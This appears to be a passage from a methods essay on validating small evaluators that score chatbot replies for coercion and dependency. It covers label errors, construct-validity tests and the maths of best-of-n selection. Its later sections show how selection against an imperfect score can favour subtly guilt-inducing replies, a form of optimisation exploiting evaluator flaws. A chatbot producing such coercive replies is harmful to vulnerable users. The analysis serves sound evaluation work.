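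Generated dialogues can also end up with the wrong label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, had a language model combine pairs of dialogues with the same label into new ones, and asked three people to check 200 of the results. At least two of the three accepted the label for 186. The 14 that failed this check included 11 of the 102 dialogues meant to be free of manipulation, about one in nine, but only 3 of the 98 meant to contain it. An evaluator trained on such data would therefore be trained on some manipulative dialogues marked harmless, probably the subtle ones.

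### Labels from a larger model

A developer with plenty of real replies can use a large model to rate them and train the small model on those ratings. The small model then learns to apply the rubric as the large model does, mistakes included, and using the large model to label another 100,000 replies won't correct those mistakes.

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, write the expected error as two terms:

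error ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

P is the true probability of each label given the text, P_S is the large model's estimate, and P̂ is what the small model learns. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. More training data reduces the second term, which is the gap between the small model and the large model that labels its training data, but not the first, which is the large model's own error.

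RoBERTa was trained on human labels and on labels from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. For film reviews, the source of the labels made almost no difference. The other three tasks were harder. The table gives macro-F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that weights rare and common categories equally.

| Task | Human labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels | 7B labels, partly replaced |
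|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95.2 |
| Political stance | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 78.0 |
| Offensive tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 74.1 |

The larger labeler was worse than the smaller one on offensive tweets, and both did poorly on rare categories, so they may also do poorly on coercion. For the last column, Lu and Smith prompted the 7B model several times with different examples and used a human label wherever its answer changed. They say that their remedies recover 60 to 75 per cent of the loss, but this one recovered over 90 per cent of the lost macro-F1 on the two hardest tasks. It therefore seems worthwhile to have people label the items on which the large model's answers vary. This method can't catch errors that the model makes consistently.

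Both labelers were small by current standards, and a stronger model would probably shrink the first term for product categories. For coercion, the term also depends on whose definition is treated as correct, and a stronger model doesn't resolve that.

A large model's ratings can also shift with words unrelated to the reply. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (Tamai and Dan, September 2026) describes a simulation of 20 students who sometimes took their troubles to a chatbot. After each consultation, a separate call to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI had changed. The model received the student's message, the chatbot's reply and a label for the type of message. One of the Japanese labels translates roughly as "explosive dependence".

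Tamai and Dan then replaced the labels with neutral ones. The table shows how the evaluator changed each variable, on average, after replies from a chatbot that affirmed everything. The variables run from 0 to 1.

| Message | Estimated change | Original label | Neutral label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels calmest with the AI | Happiness | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| | Stress | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| | AI dependence | +0.43 | +0.37 |
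| Has quarreled with a classmate | Happiness | −0.06 | +0.16 |
| | Stress | −0.06 | −0.30 |

The student's messages came from fixed templates, so the label was the main difference. Removing it turned a small loss of happiness into a gain, while the estimate for dependence moved much less. By the end of the neutral run, no student had stopped attending school, compared with five to eight in runs with the original labels. Tamai and Dan ran this test once, in one simulated classroom, and treat it as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size. Even so, a developer who asks a model to rate template-made replies should first strip category names from the text. Otherwise the names influence the ratings, and a small evaluator trained on those ratings learns the same bias.

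### Small evaluators against prompted judges

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* reports that trained encoders match or beat prompted models on sentiment and topic classification at a much lower cost. Much of the evidence in those tasks comes from single words. Results for social constructs are more mixed.

*The repeated adjustment of measurement protocols method for developing high-validity text classifiers* (2025) compares ways of detecting misunderstanding. Researchers first coded 21,815 sentences by hand. A trained BERT encoder reached a Matthews correlation (a correlation between predicted and human yes-or-no labels) of 0.69, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for hand-written rules.

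Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, had people use a seven-point scale to rate how much trust, sociability and competence social media posts attribute to a person or group. They trained the encoder BERTweet on about 980 posts. BERTweet matched the exact human rating slightly more often than GPT-4o for sociability and competence, but less often for trust. GPT-4o had the higher F1 score on all three, which suggests BERTweet did worse on the less common ratings. GPT-5.2, a later model, was no better than GPT-4o overall.

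Mental manipulation is the closest of these constructs to coercion. Gao and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, far larger than DistilRoBERTa, on dialogues from films, web videos and courtrooms.

| Construct | Measure | Trained model | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Matthews correlation | BERT, 0.69 | GPT-4o, 0.47 |
| Trust | Exact rating | BERTweet, 35% | GPT-4o, 43% |
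| Sociability | Exact rating | BERTweet, 46% | GPT-4o, 44% |
| Competence | Exact rating | BERTweet, 36% | GPT-4o, 34% |
| Manipulation, films | Accuracy | MiniCPM3-4B, 79% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 75% |
| Manipulation, web videos | Accuracy | Phi-3.5-Mini, 81% | GPT-5 Chat, 71% |

About 70 per cent of the web-video dialogues in the test were manipulative, so a model that always answered "yes" would be almost as accurate as GPT-5 Chat. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 Chat flagged about 85 per cent of the harmless dialogues as manipulative. The trained Phi model flagged 23 per cent of them and missed 17 per cent of the manipulative ones. Some of the Phi model's advantage comes from having learned what these particular annotators counted as manipulative, which GPT-5 Chat had not been shown.

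The test was also fairly easy. Gao and colleagues used only dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. To find enough manipulation among 102,000 candidates, they first searched with a language model and a list of key phrases, then added some of the dialogues that the search had not flagged. Manipulation in unfamiliar wording is therefore probably rarer in the dataset than in real conversations, which leaves a model fewer examples of it to learn from.

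Training a model on the particular task seems to matter more than building it for classification. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested a commercial classification model without training it on the tasks. The model trailed the best language model on 14 of 15 tasks, by a median of 11.6 points of macro-F1.

Prompted judges also have weaknesses. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) found in *Navigating the Prompt Space* that accuracy varied with the model, the task and the number of texts per request, and that adding more explanation to a prompt sometimes lowered accuracy. Tamai and Dan's evaluator gave different answers to identical inputs in 15 of 22 cases, even at a temperature of 0. A trained encoder gives the same answer to identical inputs, but retraining it can change its answers. When trained on human labels, five copies of Lu and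 Smith's RoBERTa disagreed on 18 per cent of the political texts.

The case for small evaluators is weakest on transfer to new data. Gao and colleagues split each dataset at random, so they tested on unseen dialogues from the same source as the training data. They leave testing across platforms to future work. A developer who trains a classifier on workers' role-played conversations and deploys it on a companion app has little reason to expect the accuracies in the table.

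### What 512 tokens leave out

RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 English words, because they have learned position vectors for only 512 positions. If a user's messages average 30 words and a chatbot's replies 80, about three and a half exchanges fit in the evaluator's input.

An easily overlooked software setting determines which part of an overlong text is dropped. A common default keeps the beginning and drops the end. If the developer joins the conversation and the candidate reply into one text, with the reply last, a long enough conversation will cause the whole reply to be dropped. The evaluator then receives the same text for every candidate and gives them all the same score. Keeping the end avoids this but loses the start, where the student may have said that pressure makes things worse. It also hides repetition, because the evaluator can't tell the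 fortieth invitation to check in tomorrow from the first if the earlier ones have been dropped.

Some newer encoders accept thousands of tokens, but the longer input helps only if the raters also read the whole conversation, since a rating based on the last two messages contains no information about the earlier ones.

Prompted judges can read much more text than small classifiers, but doing so takes more compute. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could detect parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided attachments to a character. The model reread the whole conversation five times after every message, which took about ten times as many tokens as running the chatbot alone. When all five readings had to agree, it flagged all ten parasocial conversations and none of the 20 others.

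That result, however, provides little evidence about long conversations. Claude wrote all 30 dialogues, and the judge identified the parasocial ones after 2.2 messages on average. Those messages would usually fit within 512 tokens. Reading further mostly gave the judge more chances to make mistakes. With a majority vote, it wrongly flagged six of the ten conversations in which the chatbot only flattered the user, after 13.5 messages on average. The perfect score is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17 per cent.

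### Where a small model is good enough

The evidence is best for features that a reader can find in a short passage, when people have labeled a few thousand examples with decent agreement and the new text comes from the same source. The misunderstanding study meets these conditions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .79 between coders. A score for controlling language in a single chatbot's replies could also meet them, but a score for dependency could not. Results from the larger trained models in Gao and colleagues' study suggest that detecting manipulation within a short dialogue is also feasible, though nobody has shown that an encoder the size of DistilRoBERTa can match those models.

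A developer can also combine the two approaches by using the small model's scores when its confidence is high and sending the other replies to a prompted judge. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, this arrangement matched the language model used alone. But it only works if the small model has low confidence when it is wrong, and a shortcut produces confident errors. The gentle reply about the student's broken rule contains no orders and offers a choice, so the crude evaluator would give it the lowest score and never send it to the judge. Sending the judge a random sample of the high-confidence cases would at least show how often that happens.

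## Testing whether a score tracks its construct

Before asking experts or users to judge a coercion score, a developer can check whether it correlates with other scores and responds to edited replies as a measure of coercion should. Most of these checks need few new ratings, and a failure usually points to a particular fault.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A single correlation between an evaluator's scores and human ratings can't show whether the evaluator measures coercion or something that tends to accompany it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and correlating all the resulting scores. They regarded every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because scores always depend partly on the method used to obtain them. Raters, for example,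 let a general impression influence all their judgments (the halo effect). In one early set of ratings, teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with the quality of their voices.

Suppose two small evaluators and a team of coders score the same replies for coercion and dependency. The numbers below are invented. Each number in parentheses is a reliability, which is the correlation between two trained copies of an evaluator or between two halves of the coding team.

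| | Evaluator: coercion | Evaluator: dependency | Coders: coercion | Coders: dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: coercion | (.92) | | | |
| Evaluator: dependency | .40 | (.90) | | |
| Coders: coercion | .62 | .20 | (.82) | |
| Coders: dependency | .18 | .55 | .30 | (.78) |

The correlations of .62 and .55 are the evidence of convergence, because each compares different methods of measuring the same construct. For discrimination, they should be higher than .20 and .18, the correlations between scores that share neither construct nor method. They should also be higher than .40 and .30, the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail this last comparison.

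The matrix also shows how much the method contributes to the correlations. Coercion and dependency correlate about .19 across methods but .40 when evaluators supply both scores, so the evaluators probably share something besides the constructs, such as an encoder or a set of training replies. The coders show a smaller halo effect (.30 against .19). Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement is that the constructs relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods are used. Checking this takes at least three constructs, so the developer would have to add autonomy support.

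Now suppose that both evaluators measure only how unpleasant a reply is.

| | Evaluator: coercion | Evaluator: dependency | Coders: coercion | Coders: dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: coercion | (.92) | | | |
| Evaluator: dependency | .88 | (.90) | | |
| Coders: coercion | .50 | .49 | (.82) | |
| Coders: dependency | .44 | .45 | .30 | (.78) |

The coercion evaluator predicts the dependency ratings almost as well as the dependency evaluator does, and the two evaluators' scores correlate nearly as strongly as those of two copies of one evaluator would. This refutes the claim that the developer has two measures. A developer who looked only at the correlations with the matching ratings, .50 and .45, might miss the problem. Both evaluators may be measuring unpleasantness, but that would remain a guess until someone rated the replies for it.

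Campbell and Fiske found real cases of the same problem. In one study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence correlated .46 with an objective measure of intelligence, but they also correlated .46 with an objective measure of effort. Peers' ratings of effort correlated slightly less with the effort measure, at .40.

The coders in such a matrix are a weaker check on the evaluator if it was trained on their ratings. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. An evaluator's agreement with the people whose ratings trained it lies towards the reliability end. If the evaluator and coders share a bias against bluntness, all four correlations between them rise together. The developer can still learn something by comparing the four correlations, but not from their absolute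 size. A separate team working from its own instructions would provide a harder test.

A developer with two evaluators can fill in one part of the matrix without human ratings by correlating their scores. If the correlation is close to the scores' reliabilities, the two evaluators are probably measuring the same thing under different names.

### Editing one thing at a time

Correlations don't show what causes a score to change, and Borsboom argues that validity depends entirely on that cause. *Text Psychometrics*, by Low, Mair and colleagues, describes an experiment that would test the cause for a measure of anxiety. Researchers would randomly assign people to a relaxing or a stressful task, ask them to write about how they feel, and check that the relaxed group scores lower. The experiment is easier with chatbot replies because the developer can edit the text directly.

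The developer writes four versions of one reply, varying pressure and tone independently. The scores here are again invented.

| Pressure | Tone | Reply | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Warm | "You could stop now or do one more hour. I'm rooting for you either way!" | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| High | Warm | "You have to stop now, superstar. I'd be so sad if you let us both down!" | 3.8 | 1.9 |
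| Low | Cold | "You could stop now or do one more hour. It makes no difference to me." | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| High | Cold | "You have to stop now. Carrying on would be letting yourself down again." | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Adding pressure raises X's score by 2.45 points on average, and making the tone colder raises it by 0.25. The same changes raise Y's score by 0.65 and 1.95, so Y mostly measures coldness. An ordinary test set could easily fail to reveal this. If all its pushy replies were cold and all its gentle ones warm, the pushy replies would score 2.7 points higher on X and 2.6 points higher on Y, and the developer would have no reason to prefer either.

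The four versions answer the same user about the same problem, so differences in topic can't explain a change in score. But edits rarely change only one thing, and the warm, high-pressure version above also adds a nickname. The developer should ask raters who don't know the purpose of the test to judge both pressure and tone, and discard any set in which an edit meant to change one also changed the other. If every high-pressure version contains "you have to", an evaluator that only detects that phrase will pass, so some versions should apply pressure through guilt or a loaded choice instead. Failing on well-made pairs is strong evidence against the intended interpretation of the score, but passing is evidence only about the kinds of pressure included in the pairs.

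### Known groups and obvious examples

A known-groups test compares groups of replies that should score differently. A developer might ask volunteers to write some replies that push a student to go to bed and others that leave the choice open. Li and colleagues suggest adding borderline cases and measuring the separation between groups with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. By convention a *d* of 0.8 is large, but if the scores in each group follow a bell curve, it means that a random pushy reply outscores a random gentle one only 71 per cent of the time. An evaluator that can't separate the groups at all has failed badly. Even a *d* of 0.8 may be too small for an evaluator that has to choose between two replies.

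In their first study, Low and colleagues asked whether models recognize the most obvious expressions of a construct. They used conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free text-message counseling service, which counselors had labeled with issues such as grief, bullying and self-harm. For each of 13 issues, a model classified 600 test conversations by whether they involved the issue. The researchers then gave the same models a list of phrases that every clinician they consulted had rated highly typical of the issue.

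| Model | AUC on conversations | Typical phrases recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| Word counts (LIWC), 4,000 training conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Gemma 7B, prompted | 0.82 | 91% |
| Similarity to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, prompted | 0.61 | 92% |

Four models that look identical on the usual measure recognize between half and all of the obvious phrases. Increasing the word-count model's training data from 100 to 4,000 conversations raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.82 but not the share of phrases it recognized, which went from 80 to 77 per cent.

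Two of the high percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. The model that scored 100 per cent compares each text with phrases from the same list that Low and colleagues used for the test, so it was almost certain to recognize them. Gemma 2B recognized 92 per cent, although it did little better than guessing on real conversations. The list contains only positive examples, so a model that labelled everything positive would score 100 per cent. A list for coercion would need to include both threats and harmless phrases that resemble them, such as "breathe" and "close the window if you're cold".

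In their second study, Low and colleagues built a model to predict which conversations with suicidal people ended with a counselor's team requesting emergency services. The model used 49 risk factors for suicide and some features of the conversation. They trained it on 3,500 conversations and tested it on 2,358, of which 206 (9 per cent) had led to a request. It did about as well with the first three-quarters of the messages as with all of them, which suggests it could give an early warning.

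The most informative risk factor was mention of lethal means. That result partly reflects the choice of comparison group, which consisted of people who had expressed suicidal desire but had no plan, means or timeframe. The third most informative feature was how much the person wrote relative to the counselor, which isn't a risk factor for suicide. A coercion evaluator could likewise pass a known-groups test because the developer sorted the replies by the same feature that the evaluator detects, or because the groups differ in something incidental like length.

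### What the score adds to length and sentiment

Incremental validity is how much a score improves predictions beyond what simpler measurements achieve. To test it, the developer first predicts the human ratings from each reply's length and sentiment (how positive or negative the wording is), then adds the evaluator's score and measures how much the predictions improve on new replies.

A score can correlate with coders' ratings and still add nothing to what reply length predicts. Suppose that length correlates .50 with coders' coercion ratings and .80 with the evaluator's score. If the score correlates .40 with the ratings, it adds nothing, because length fully accounts for that correlation (.50 × .80 = .40). If the score correlates .60 with the ratings, adding it to length raises the share of their variance explained from 25 to 36 per cent.

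As an example, Li and colleagues examined a gratitude score for Reddit comments, which predicts human labels from sentence embeddings (vectors that represent whole sentences). Length and style explained 2 per cent of the variation in the score, and topic features explained 78 per cent. Predicting the labels from all of these features gave an AUC of 0.966, and adding the score raised it to 0.983. This halved the share of differently labelled pairs of comments that were ranked in the wrong order, from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent.

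They take the 78 per cent as a sign that the score is largely recoverable from irrelevant features. This seems too harsh. The topic features come from the frequencies of words, including words like "thanks", so the "irrelevant" features probably include the best evidence of gratitude. Sentiment poses the same problem for coercion. Threats tend to be negative, so a developer who removes everything that sentiment can explain will remove some of the coercion too. A developer could reasonably control only for features that the definition makes irrelevant, such as length, and report the result both with and without sentiment. A better sign of trouble in the gratitude example is that a sarcastic insult beginning "Yeah thank you" was scored as grateful.

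### New domains and small changes

Holding out a whole source of replies is a harder test than a random split, which lets a classifier score well by learning shortcuts peculiar to the source. Manir and Oates's benchmark has six categories of failure, so someone could train the evaluators on five and test them on the sixth. They could also train on a study coach's replies and test on a companion app's.

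A large drop in accuracy in a new domain, such as a companion app, would refute the claim that the evaluator measures coercion wherever it occurs. The evaluator may be relying on a shortcut, but pressure may also take other forms in the new domain, or raters may apply the rubric differently. The developer should first measure how well raters agree there. It also helps to check the order of the scores separately from their level, because a uniform shift makes a fixed alarm threshold unreliable but doesn't affect comparisons between replies.

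A milder version of the same test is to make harmless changes to the software. Li and colleagues built eight variants of the gratitude score by changing the encoder, the pooling method and the treatment of capitals and punctuation. The intraclass correlation was .85 for a single variant and .98 for the average of all eight. Most developers deploy one variant, so .85 is the relevant figure.

### Whether a text representation can identify a construct

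Li and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for this testing. They argue that a representation learned only from unlabeled text can't identify a construct by itself.

If every reply arises from two independent hidden quantities, its pressure *c* and its length *z*, each with the same normal distribution, then plotting the replies by *c* and *z* gives a round cloud. Rotating the axes leaves the cloud unchanged, so a model trained only to fit the texts can fit them equally well with its axes at any angle, provided that it undoes the rotation when it generates text. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first axis is (*c* + *z*)/√2, which correlates .71 with pressure and .71 with length. The texts alone provide no evidence that this is the wrong axis. The proof extends the argument to any number of hidden quantities.

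The proof depends on the cloud of points being round. With other distributions, a model can sometimes recover the original axes, but a person would still have to work out which axis represents pressure.

It also doesn't apply directly to small evaluators, because they are trained on ratings, which favor one direction over the others. But that direction reflects whatever the raters responded to, including any bias they share. If some other feature always accompanied pressure in the training replies, the original problem returns, because the two can't be separated using the ratings. For a supervised evaluator, the doubt therefore concerns the labels and the choice of replies more than the representation. Li and colleagues expect that larger encoders won't solve the problem, because a better encoder preserves more of everything in the text, including what is irrelevant.

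One remedy they propose is to subtract the score of a neutralized rewrite:

adjusted score = score(reply) − score(rewrite without the construct)

A language model might rewrite the reply to the student as "You mentioned a rule about all-nighters. It's late, and you could plan tomorrow in the morning." If the original scores 3.4 and the rewrite 1.9, the adjusted score is the difference, 1.5, which excludes whatever the topic added to both scores.

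Li and colleagues have not tested this attractive idea on data, and it could go wrong in several ways. The rewriting model's definition of pressure replaces the raters'. If the model also makes the reply more polite, the difference in scores will include the effect of politeness. Subtracting one score from the other also combines their random errors. For now, edited pairs that people have checked seem a safer way to apply the same principle.

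Li and colleagues then used seven dimensions to code 17 influential papers that measure social concepts in text, such as emotions, hate speech and political ideology.

| Dimension | Yes | Partial | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the construct | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Face or content validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Reliability or stability | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
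| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Handling of confounding features | 0 | 14 | 3 |

Most of the papers define what they measure and show that the measurement is consistent, but none fully shows that its score differs from irrelevant features of the text. The paper on how teachers take up what their students say is the only one with a "yes" for convergent validity and the only one with a "yes" for prediction.

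The coding has weaknesses, which Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. They report no second coder or agreement figures. The count of zero for confounding reflects a strict standard, since a "yes" required formal methods of causal inference. Still, many of the 17 papers train models on human labels, so the survey is more directly relevant to small evaluators than the proof is.

### Revising the definition and the classifier together

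When an evaluator fails one of these tests, the fault may lie with the model or with the definition that the raters used. Goddard and Gillespie, in *The repeated adjustment of measurement protocols method for developing high-validity text classifiers*, describe a procedure called RAMP for addressing both. Its three stages are manual coding, classifier development, and a joint evaluation of the two. At each stage, researchers use surprising results in the data to revise the concept or how they measure it, and then try again.

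Their case study was misunderstanding in online dialogue. In *Codebook for identifying misunderstandings in online dialogue (Version 1)*, coders read each sentence in isolation. In the final *Codebook for identifying misunderstandings in online dialogue*, they read the sentences in order, with the surrounding conversation. Coders need that context to classify a question like "What does X mean?", which asks for clarification if the other person has just mentioned X, and for new information if nobody has. The final version also excludes remarks such as "that's a common misconception", because they express disagreement.

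Both versions cover only misunderstanding that someone states explicitly, but the final one names the construct accurately, as "reported misunderstanding". It also adds an instruction to ignore any misunderstanding that coders notice but the speakers don't. The new name is narrower and describes what coders can find in a text, much as "dependency-inviting language" describes what a score based on single replies can measure.

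A team working on coercion could do the same. Suppose a trial classifier gives "Breathe. Sip some water." a high score. If the raters also marked such replies as coercive, the rubric needs a rule about harmless instructions. If they didn't, the training set needs more examples of them. A team that finished labelling before training any classifier would find the gap in the rubric too late to fix it easily.

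Repeated revision can narrow the construct, because the easiest way to improve both agreement and accuracy is to drop the hard cases. After several rounds, "coercion" might mean little more than explicit orders. The team can guard against this by keeping every example that a revision excludes and reporting how many there are. The team also needs a final test set that nobody looked at during the revisions.

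### Cost, luck and the choice of tests

*From Prompts to Constructs* argues that the evidence needed grows with the ambition of the claim, and that classifying text may require only basic accuracy checks. This gives some support to developers who may object that all this testing costs too much for a model whose main attraction is that it's cheap. Basic checks seem enough for a score called "contains an order", but a developer who calls a score "coercion" and uses it to decide which replies users see is making a much bigger claim.

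These tests also take little work. If three people each rate a hundred replies in four versions, they make 1,200 ratings, which takes about ten hours in total at 30 seconds per rating. The correlations between evaluators and the incremental tests mostly reuse scores and ratings that the developer already has.

The more serious objection is that a bad evaluator can pass. If a worthless evaluator had a 5 per cent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it would pass at least one of them 64 per cent of the time, and its developer could publish only that result. Even without luck, a developer who knows that an evaluator misses guilt can choose tests that contain only threats. Low and colleagues mention a deeper version of this objection, taken from Borsboom, that two measures can agree with each other and both be invalid.

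The usual protection is to specify the tests and expected results in advance and report all of them. A worthless evaluator would pass by chance on five independent tests about once in three million attempts, but real tests are seldom independent. An evaluator that actually measures unpleasantness could pass a known-groups test, a transfer test and a comparison with coders, all for the same bad reason, so five different kinds of test are worth more than fifty of one kind. Edited pairs deserve the most weight because they come closest to showing what causes the score to change. Li and colleagues also recommend a negative control, an outcome that the score should not predict. Something is wrong with a coercion score if it predicts which template a dialogue came from among replies that coders rated equally coercive.

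It also helps if someone other than the developer writes the edited pairs, ideally without knowing how the evaluator works. A developer who retrains the evaluator on the pairs it failed will need new pairs to test whether the fault is gone, because the old ones are now training data.

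## What best-of-n selection does to an imperfect score

In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes *n* replies to the same prompt, an evaluator scores each one, and the software returns the reply with the best score. Manir and Oates's five-candidate system is a variant that uses different randomness settings for the candidates. With the same chatbot and evaluator, selection that improves the replies when *n* is 5 can make them worse when *n* is 64.

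### The average gain

Let "quality" mean a reply's true freedom from coercion, and turn the coercion score round so that higher is better. Suppose that, among all the replies the chatbot might give to one prompt, quality and score follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in each) with correlation ρ. A reply that scores *z* standard deviations above average then has an expected quality ρ*z* standard deviations above average. The winner's score is, on average, as far above the mean as the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve. If that distance is *m*ₙ and the standard deviation of quality is σ, then:

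expected gain in quality = ρ × σ × *m*ₙ

The value of *m*ₙ is about 1.16 for 5 candidates and 2.34 for 64, so using almost thirteen times as many candidates only doubles the gain. The values in the table are based on an assumed correlation of .5 between true coercion and the score, and an assumed standard deviation of 0.6 points for each on the five-point scale.

| Candidates | *m*ₙ | Fall in the coercion score | Fall in true coercion |
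|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.70 |

A developer who reports the change in the score would claim twice the real improvement. Selecting from 64 candidates with this evaluator improves the replies only as much as selecting from five with a perfect one. Still, the replies keep getting better as *n* grows, so an imperfect score doesn't by itself make selection harmful.

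How much the score overstates the gain in quality depends on how widely the scores vary. If the score is quality plus independent noise, a correlation of .5 between score and quality means that the noise has three times the variance of quality, and only a quarter of the rise in the score reflects higher quality. An evaluator trained to minimize squared error tends to make predictions closer to the average. If its predictions were correct on average at every score, it wouldn't overstate the gain. But training encourages this only for replies like those in the training set, and only as measured by the raters' labels.

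The formula uses the correlation among replies to the same prompt, which can be much lower than the correlation on an ordinary test set. Suppose differences between conversations account for 64 per cent of the variation in coercion ratings, and an evaluator predicts each conversation's average perfectly but can't distinguish between replies within a conversation. Its scores will correlate .80 with the ratings across the test set, but using them to select replies will be no better than choosing at random.

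When the software selects on a weighted sum of several scores, ρ is the correlation between freedom from coercion and the whole sum. If the chatbot's warmer replies tend to be more coercive, a large weight on supportiveness could make that correlation negative. Each extra candidate would then make the selected reply more coercive on average, even if the sum includes a good coercion evaluator's score.

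### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Real scores needn't follow a bell curve, but a more general formula covers any continuous score. Give each possible reply a rank *u* between 0 and 1, so that a reply at 0.9 outscores 90 per cent of the others. The winner of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* candidates do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. The probability density of the winner's rank is therefore *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. If Q(*u*) is the average quality of replies at rank *u*, the average quality of the chosen replies is:

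V(*n*) = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ d*u*

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this known identity to work out when extra candidates do harm. The formula contains only ranks, so changing the scores without changing their order has no effect. The number of candidates affects only how much weight each part of the ranking receives.

| Candidates | Half of winners rank above | Winners from the top eighth | Winners from the top 1% |
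|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87th percentile | 49% | 5% |
| 16 | 96th percentile | 88% | 15% |
| 64 | 99th percentile | almost 100% | 47% |

A system that picks the best of five candidates selects from a fairly broad band of high-scoring replies. A shortcut that misranks a tenth of all replies would affect its output a great deal, while a fault confined to one reply in a thousand would have little effect. With 64 candidates, nearly half the replies that users see come from the top 1 per cent, and an ordinary test set of a few hundred replies contains very few of these.

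Suppose an evaluator ranks a chatbot's replies perfectly, except for the 2 per cent that apply guilt so gently that the evaluator places them above all the others. These replies have a quality of 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, while the quality of the rest rises steadily with rank from 2 to almost 4. This evaluator puts 96 per cent of pairs in the right order, which most developers would be very pleased with.

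| Candidates | Average quality of the chosen reply | Chosen replies that use guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 2.95 | 2% |
| 5 | 3.43 | 10% |
| 16 | 3.20 | 28% |
| 64 | 2.17 | 73% |

Quality peaks at six candidates and falls below that of a random choice at 25. Even with five candidates, when average quality has improved by half a point, users receive nearly five times as many guilt-inducing replies as they would without selection, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

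Gui and colleagues also give a formula for the effect of one more candidate:

V(*n* + 1) − V(*n*) = ∫₀¹ *u*ⁿ(1 − *u*) dQ(*u*)

A new candidate changes the result only if it beats the current best. The factor *u*ⁿ(1 − *u*) is the probability that the current best ranks below *u* and the new candidate ranks above *u*. It is largest at *u* = *n*/(*n* + 1), which is the 83rd percentile for *n* = 5 and the 98th for *n* = 64. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of V against *n* can't have more turning points than the curve of Q against *u*. If quality rises with rank and then falls, as in the example, V has a single peak. Once an extra candidate stops helping, further ones won't help either.

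However, a test with *n* candidates can't rule out a decline at larger *n*. If a fault affects only the top-scoring fraction δ of replies, the winner comes from that fraction with probability at most *n*δ. The fault could rarely affect the winner in tests with 32 candidates, yet affect most winners with several thousand.

### Distance from the base model

Researchers often measure how far selection has moved a chatbot by the KL divergence between its chosen replies and its ordinary ones. Without selection, every rank is equally likely, so the density is 1. With selection, it is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the divergence between the two is:

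∫₀¹ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This comes to 0.81 for 5 candidates and 3.17 for 64. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound on the divergence between the replies themselves, because many different replies could share a rank. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps growing. This can happen when a chatbot has only a few likely replies to a prompt, because drawing more candidates mostly produces repeats.

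A small divergence limits the harm that selection can do. Best-of-n can't make any reply more than *n* times as likely as before. If a chatbot threatens users in one reply per thousand, choosing from five candidates can raise that to at most about five per thousand, and choosing from 64 to at most about 62. But the formula gives the same bound whether the coercion score is excellent or useless, so a low divergence is not evidence that the replies have improved.

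### How errors behave at extreme scores

Whether quality keeps rising at the top of the ranking depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues first model the score as true quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality, where quality has an upper and a lower limit. An extremely high score could come from high quality or from a large error in the reply's favor, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

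The table gives the probability that a reply with a given score is good, assuming that half of all replies are good, half are bad, and good replies score one point higher on average. In the first three columns, good and bad replies have the same error distribution: normal, exponential (Laplace) or heavy-tailed (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom). In the last column, errors are normal but twice as large for bad replies.

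| Score | Normal | Exponential tails | Heavy tails | Normal, larger for bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
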